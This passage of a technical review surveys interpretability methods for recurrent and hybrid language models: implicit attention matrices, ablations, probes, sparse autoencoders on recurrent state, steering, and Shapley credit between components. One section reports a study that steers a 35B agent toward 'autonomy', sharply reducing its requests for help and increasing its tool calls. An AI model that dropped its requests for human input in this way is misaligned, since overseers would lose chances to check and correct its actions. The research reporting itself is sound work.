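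The recurrence gives the same outputs. After the third token the state is (22, 21), and the query (1, 0) returns 22. The third row of the matrix shows where the 22 came from, which can't be determined from the state alone. Token 1 contributed 10, and token 2, whose key overlaps with the query, contributed 0.6 × 20 = 12.

Forgetting adds a product over the tokens in between. In Ali and colleagues' formula for Mamba,

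$$M_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\Big) \bar{B}_j$$

where $C$ acts as the query, $\bar{B}$ as the key and $\bar{A}$ as the forgetting factor. If each new token halved the old state in the example, the third row would become (0.25, 0.3, 0), and token 2 would outweigh token 1.

With the delta rule at full writing strength, the second row of the matrix becomes (−0.48, 0.8, 0) and the third becomes (0.64, 0.6, 0). Token 1 now has a negative weight in the second output, which softmax attention never produces. Its weight in the third output falls from 1 to 0.64 because token 2 has overwritten part of what token 1 stored. Researchers would misinterpret both weights if they read the matrix as an ordinary attention map, whose weights are positive and sum to 1.

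*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) extends the implicit attention matrix to the rest of the mixer by multiplying in the gate, the activation function and the short convolution. It also derives versions for Mamba-2 and for Griffin, the design behind RecurrentGemma. These matrices explained model outputs better than the earlier version, which covered only the recurrence. This matters for hybrids because a matrix that leaves out the convolution can miss how neighbouring tokens mix.

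### Large weights and small effects

A layer of the original Mamba has a separate matrix for every channel, and each matrix is a sum over the entries of that channel's state. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision model with 384 channels to a Transformer with three heads. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are easier to inspect because all the values in a head share one matrix.

Parnichkun and colleagues, who calculate effective state-size from the same kind of matrix, warn that visualising the matrix often fails to reveal critical properties of a model. One reason is that the weights come from running the model on a single input. Changing a token can also change the keys, queries and forgetting factors, so the old matrix doesn't predict the new output.

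Another problem is that a large weight on a token may not mean the model depends on it. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure recurrent model, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found that the first token had the largest average weight in the model's matrices, increasingly so in deeper layers, much like an attention sink in a Transformer. But when Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut the link between the first and last tokens in the same model, in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, they found no strong dependence on the first token. The same test on GPT-2, a Transformer, had a pronounced effect.

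Both results can be correct. A token's contribution is its weight times its value, so a large weight on a value near zero adds little. The first study also averaged over positions, while the second tested only what reached the last token. Either way, a large entry in the matrix is a good reason to test a link, but it isn't evidence that the model depends on that link.

### Blocking information between positions

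Researchers test a link between two tokens in a Transformer by setting the attention weight between them to zero, a method called attention knockout. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) judged this difficult in Mamba because the convolution and its nonlinearity mix tokens before they reach the state. They instead replaced a token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average input, which hides the token from every later position.

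In Mamba-2.8b, hiding the subject of a factual sentence did the most damage in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the late layers carry information about the subject to later tokens, as attention does in Transformers. But their method also changes what the tokens in between receive, so it can't isolate a direct link from the subject to the end of the prompt.

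Endy and colleagues cut individual links by setting $M_{ij}$ to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time. They used 672 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that the tested models all completed correctly. Cutting the link from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2.

They also sorted the recurrent features by how slowly they forget. Cutting the link only in the slowest third did about as much damage as cutting it in all features, while cutting it in the fastest third had almost no effect. A similar test could help distinguish hybrids that use recurrence as memory from those that use it mainly to process the current token.

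The method doesn't cover the convolution, which can carry a token's content into neighbouring tokens and so around the cut. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from drawing on itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This unexplained jump suggests that the cut can disturb the model in ways that have little to do with missing information.

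### Do Transformer methods carry over?

Early tests on pure recurrent models were encouraging. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design:

- **Steering** adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. It changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15 in Mamba 2.8B and 0.2 in a similar Transformer, though it barely affected some behaviours in either.
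- **The tuned lens** reads a prediction from an intermediate layer, like the logit lens, but first applies a correction trained for that layer. As in Transformers, its predictions improved steadily with depth.
- **Probes** are simple classifiers trained on internal vectors. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice" could still recover the right answer from "Bob" prompts fairly well.

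All three rely on the residual stream, which recurrent models share with Transformers, so their success is not very surprising. Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state itself by adding the average difference between states from contrasting prompts. With a vector computed from "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV responded in French to an English request for a story about dogs. This fits the later finding by Afendulev and colleagues that the recurrent state strongly influences the language of a hybrid model's answers.

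Sharma and colleagues tested whether Mamba recalls facts in the same places as a Transformer. They ran a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, then ran it again with Pelé's name, restoring one internal vector at a time from the original run. The vectors that brought back "basketball" were at the end of the name in early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. Transformers show the same pattern. The recurrence's output mattered mostly at the end of the prompt, much like attention's output in a Transformer. Sharma and colleagues could also insert a new fact with a small change to one weight matrix.

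These results don't automatically apply to hybrids. Paulo and colleagues left out StripedHyena 7B because it contains attention, and Sharma and colleagues studied only facts stored in the weights, not items given in the prompt. In a hybrid, attention can also perform a step that a pure recurrent model has to perform with its state. Bick and colleagues found this for the final step of retrieval in Zamba2. Knowing where Mamba performs a function therefore suggests where to look in a hybrid, but each location needs a new test.

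### Finding features in the recurrent state

More recent tools, such as the sparse autoencoder, work on hybrids directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an internal vector into a few entries from a large learned dictionary, ideally entries with recognizable meanings. Most analyse the residual stream, but in *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built one for the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

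Each token writes to the state of a Gated DeltaNet layer by adding a matrix of the form $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$. Young gave the dictionary entries the same form, so that one entry can replace one of the model's own writes. In three layers, Young replaced single writes in one head and measured how much the model's prediction changed. At 92.4% of positions, replacing the write changed the prediction less than deleting it did. The median change from deletion was 2.7 times that from replacement in layer 9, but only about 1.4 times in layers 1 and 17.

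The form of the entries also makes their effect predictable. If a researcher adds a small matrix $\varepsilon\, k v^\top$ to the state at position $j$, the score of a candidate token at a later position $t$ changes by roughly

$$\varepsilon \Big(\prod_{s=j+1}^{t} \alpha_s\Big)\,(k^\top q_t)\,(v^\top u)$$

where $u$ is the vector that the model uses to score that token. The first two factors after $\varepsilon$ are the matrix entry $M_{tj}$ for a layer with forgetting but no delta rule. They measure how much of the write survives and how well the later query matches it, and the last factor measures how strongly the content favours the token. For eight dictionary entries, the formula accounted for a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects.

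Young then used the formula to steer the text. When Young wrote a chosen direction into three consecutive states at three times the usual strength, tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third. This may be the first such steering in a hybrid model. Young describes it as the first in a state space layer as well, but Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba's state.

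The dictionary is less reliable than these results suggest. Only 316 of its 2,048 entries were active on held-out text, and dictionaries trained from different random starts shared fewer than 1% of their entries. In Qwen3.5-4B, replacing writes worked no better than chance. A feature that researchers can interpret may also contribute little to the model's predictions. Deleting every use of the entries that most resembled the model's own writes raised loss by 0.005 bits per token. This test covered one head on ordinary text, so the small effect doesn't mean that the model bypasses its recurrent state.

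### Probes and steering in a large hybrid

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yap trained probes to detect five traits, such as autonomy, and turned each probe into a steering vector. In 50 scenarios where the model worked as an agent with tools, steering for autonomy cut its requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

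Successful probes didn't always give useful steering vectors. Two probes at the same layer, for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools, fitted their data almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.795 and 0.792). The tool-use vector increased tool use, while the risk vector only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. Probes can also find information that the model has finished using. Kale and colleagues tested questions that need two lookups and found that, after an attention layer had used the intermediate key, a probe could still read that key in all twelve models, although it had much less effect on the answer, or none.

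Yap found that steering for autonomy worked when applied while the model read the prompt, but not when applied only to the tokens it generated. Yap concludes that the model commits to a behaviour while reading and that the Gated DeltaNet recurrence carries the commitment forward. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because steering during reading changes both the recurrent states and attention's stored keys and values, and either could carry the effect. A researcher could separate the two by keeping the steered states and restoring the original keys and values, then doing the reverse.

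A feature found in the residual stream after a recurrent layer may not come from that layer, since the stream also contains what all earlier layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that in mixture-of-experts models such as this one, changing a vector can also send later tokens to different experts. The measured effect then combines the effect of the information in the vector with the effect of the rerouting.

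### Who deserves the credit for a hybrid's score?

A hybrid's good score doesn't by itself show that the model uses its recurrent component. The score is especially easy to misread in a converted model, where that component is the new part. The published LoLCATs conversion of Llama3.1-8B kept 97% of the original's average accuracy, but Benfeghoul and colleagues' ablation showed that the 64-token attention window was responsible for the accuracy on those benchmarks.

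Adding up the losses from separate ablations is not a good way to divide credit between components. Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 48.9% on MMLU, 23.9 points above guessing. When Borobia and colleagues removed its linear layers, the score fell by 23.9 points, and when they removed its attention layers, it fell by 27.5. These losses add up to 51.4 points, more than twice the model's margin over guessing. The model needs both components, so the sum counts their joint contribution twice.

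The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this double counting. It averages what a component adds when it joins alone and when it joins the other. With $s$ for the score in each condition, linear attention's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{\text{linear}} - s_{\text{none}}) + (s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{window}})\big]$$

For Benfeghoul and colleagues' LoLCATs-style conversion of Mistral-7B, this is

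$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(34.78 - 34.40) + (65.48 - 65.56)\big] = 0.15$$

The window contributes 30.93 points and linear attention contributes 0.15, which together make up the 31.08 points that the model gains over having no attention. These figures depend on the reliability of the ablations, and this conversion never trained its linear attention to work alone. Still, saying that linear attention contributes 0.15 of about 31 points describes that model more accurately than saying "linear attention recovers 96% of the original's performance".

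Developers can also assign credit by comparing separately trained models. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports each recurrent mixer by itself and in a hybrid with a 2,048-token window:

| Average accuracy | Recurrent only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 52.07 | 52.25 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 53.11 | 53.97 |

The new mixer leads by 1.0 point on its own and by 1.7 points in the hybrid, so its advantage persists when attention is present. By contrast, in the models that Wang and colleagues trained, a 15-point difference in recall between two mixers vanished once they added attention. Neither comparison shows how much a finished hybrid relies on its recurrent layers.

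Benchmark scores can also make it harder to tell which component deserves credit. Bick and colleagues found that MMLU performance can depend on a few retrieval heads, and that replacing one of these heads in a pretrained recurrent model with attention improved its MMLU score more than adding attention anywhere else. A hybrid's lead over a recurrent model on MMLU may therefore reflect its ability to pick out the letter of the correct answer rather than greater knowledge.

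### Should developers publish component results?

The main reason to report component results beside benchmark scores is that they take little extra work to produce. Switching off a component needs no training, only a few more benchmark runs. Had the LoLCATs results included a row for the window alone, readers would have seen the problem in 2024 instead of a year later. Interpretability researchers could also use such results to see which layers they shouldn't ignore, and engineers compressing a model could use them to avoid deleting something it needs.

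The objection to a routine table of ablation numbers is that they mislead without controls, and the table would spread them more widely. Verma's retelling of the perplexity figures for Qwen3.5-0.8B is an example. A developer could also choose the ablation that makes a favoured component look essential.

That is a strong argument against publishing a single headline figure, but a weak one against publishing enough results to check it. A useful report would include at least:

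- loss and accuracy with both components on, each one off, and both off
- some prompts whose answers lie outside any attention window
- random removals that match the ablation in position as well as number, with every trial listed
- one transplant between matched prompts

The transplant takes the most work because it requires writing matched prompts and checking that the software uses the restored state. It is probably worth the effort for a model that others will study or build on, because removal alone would have missed the recurrent layers that guide retrieval in Qwen3.5-27B.
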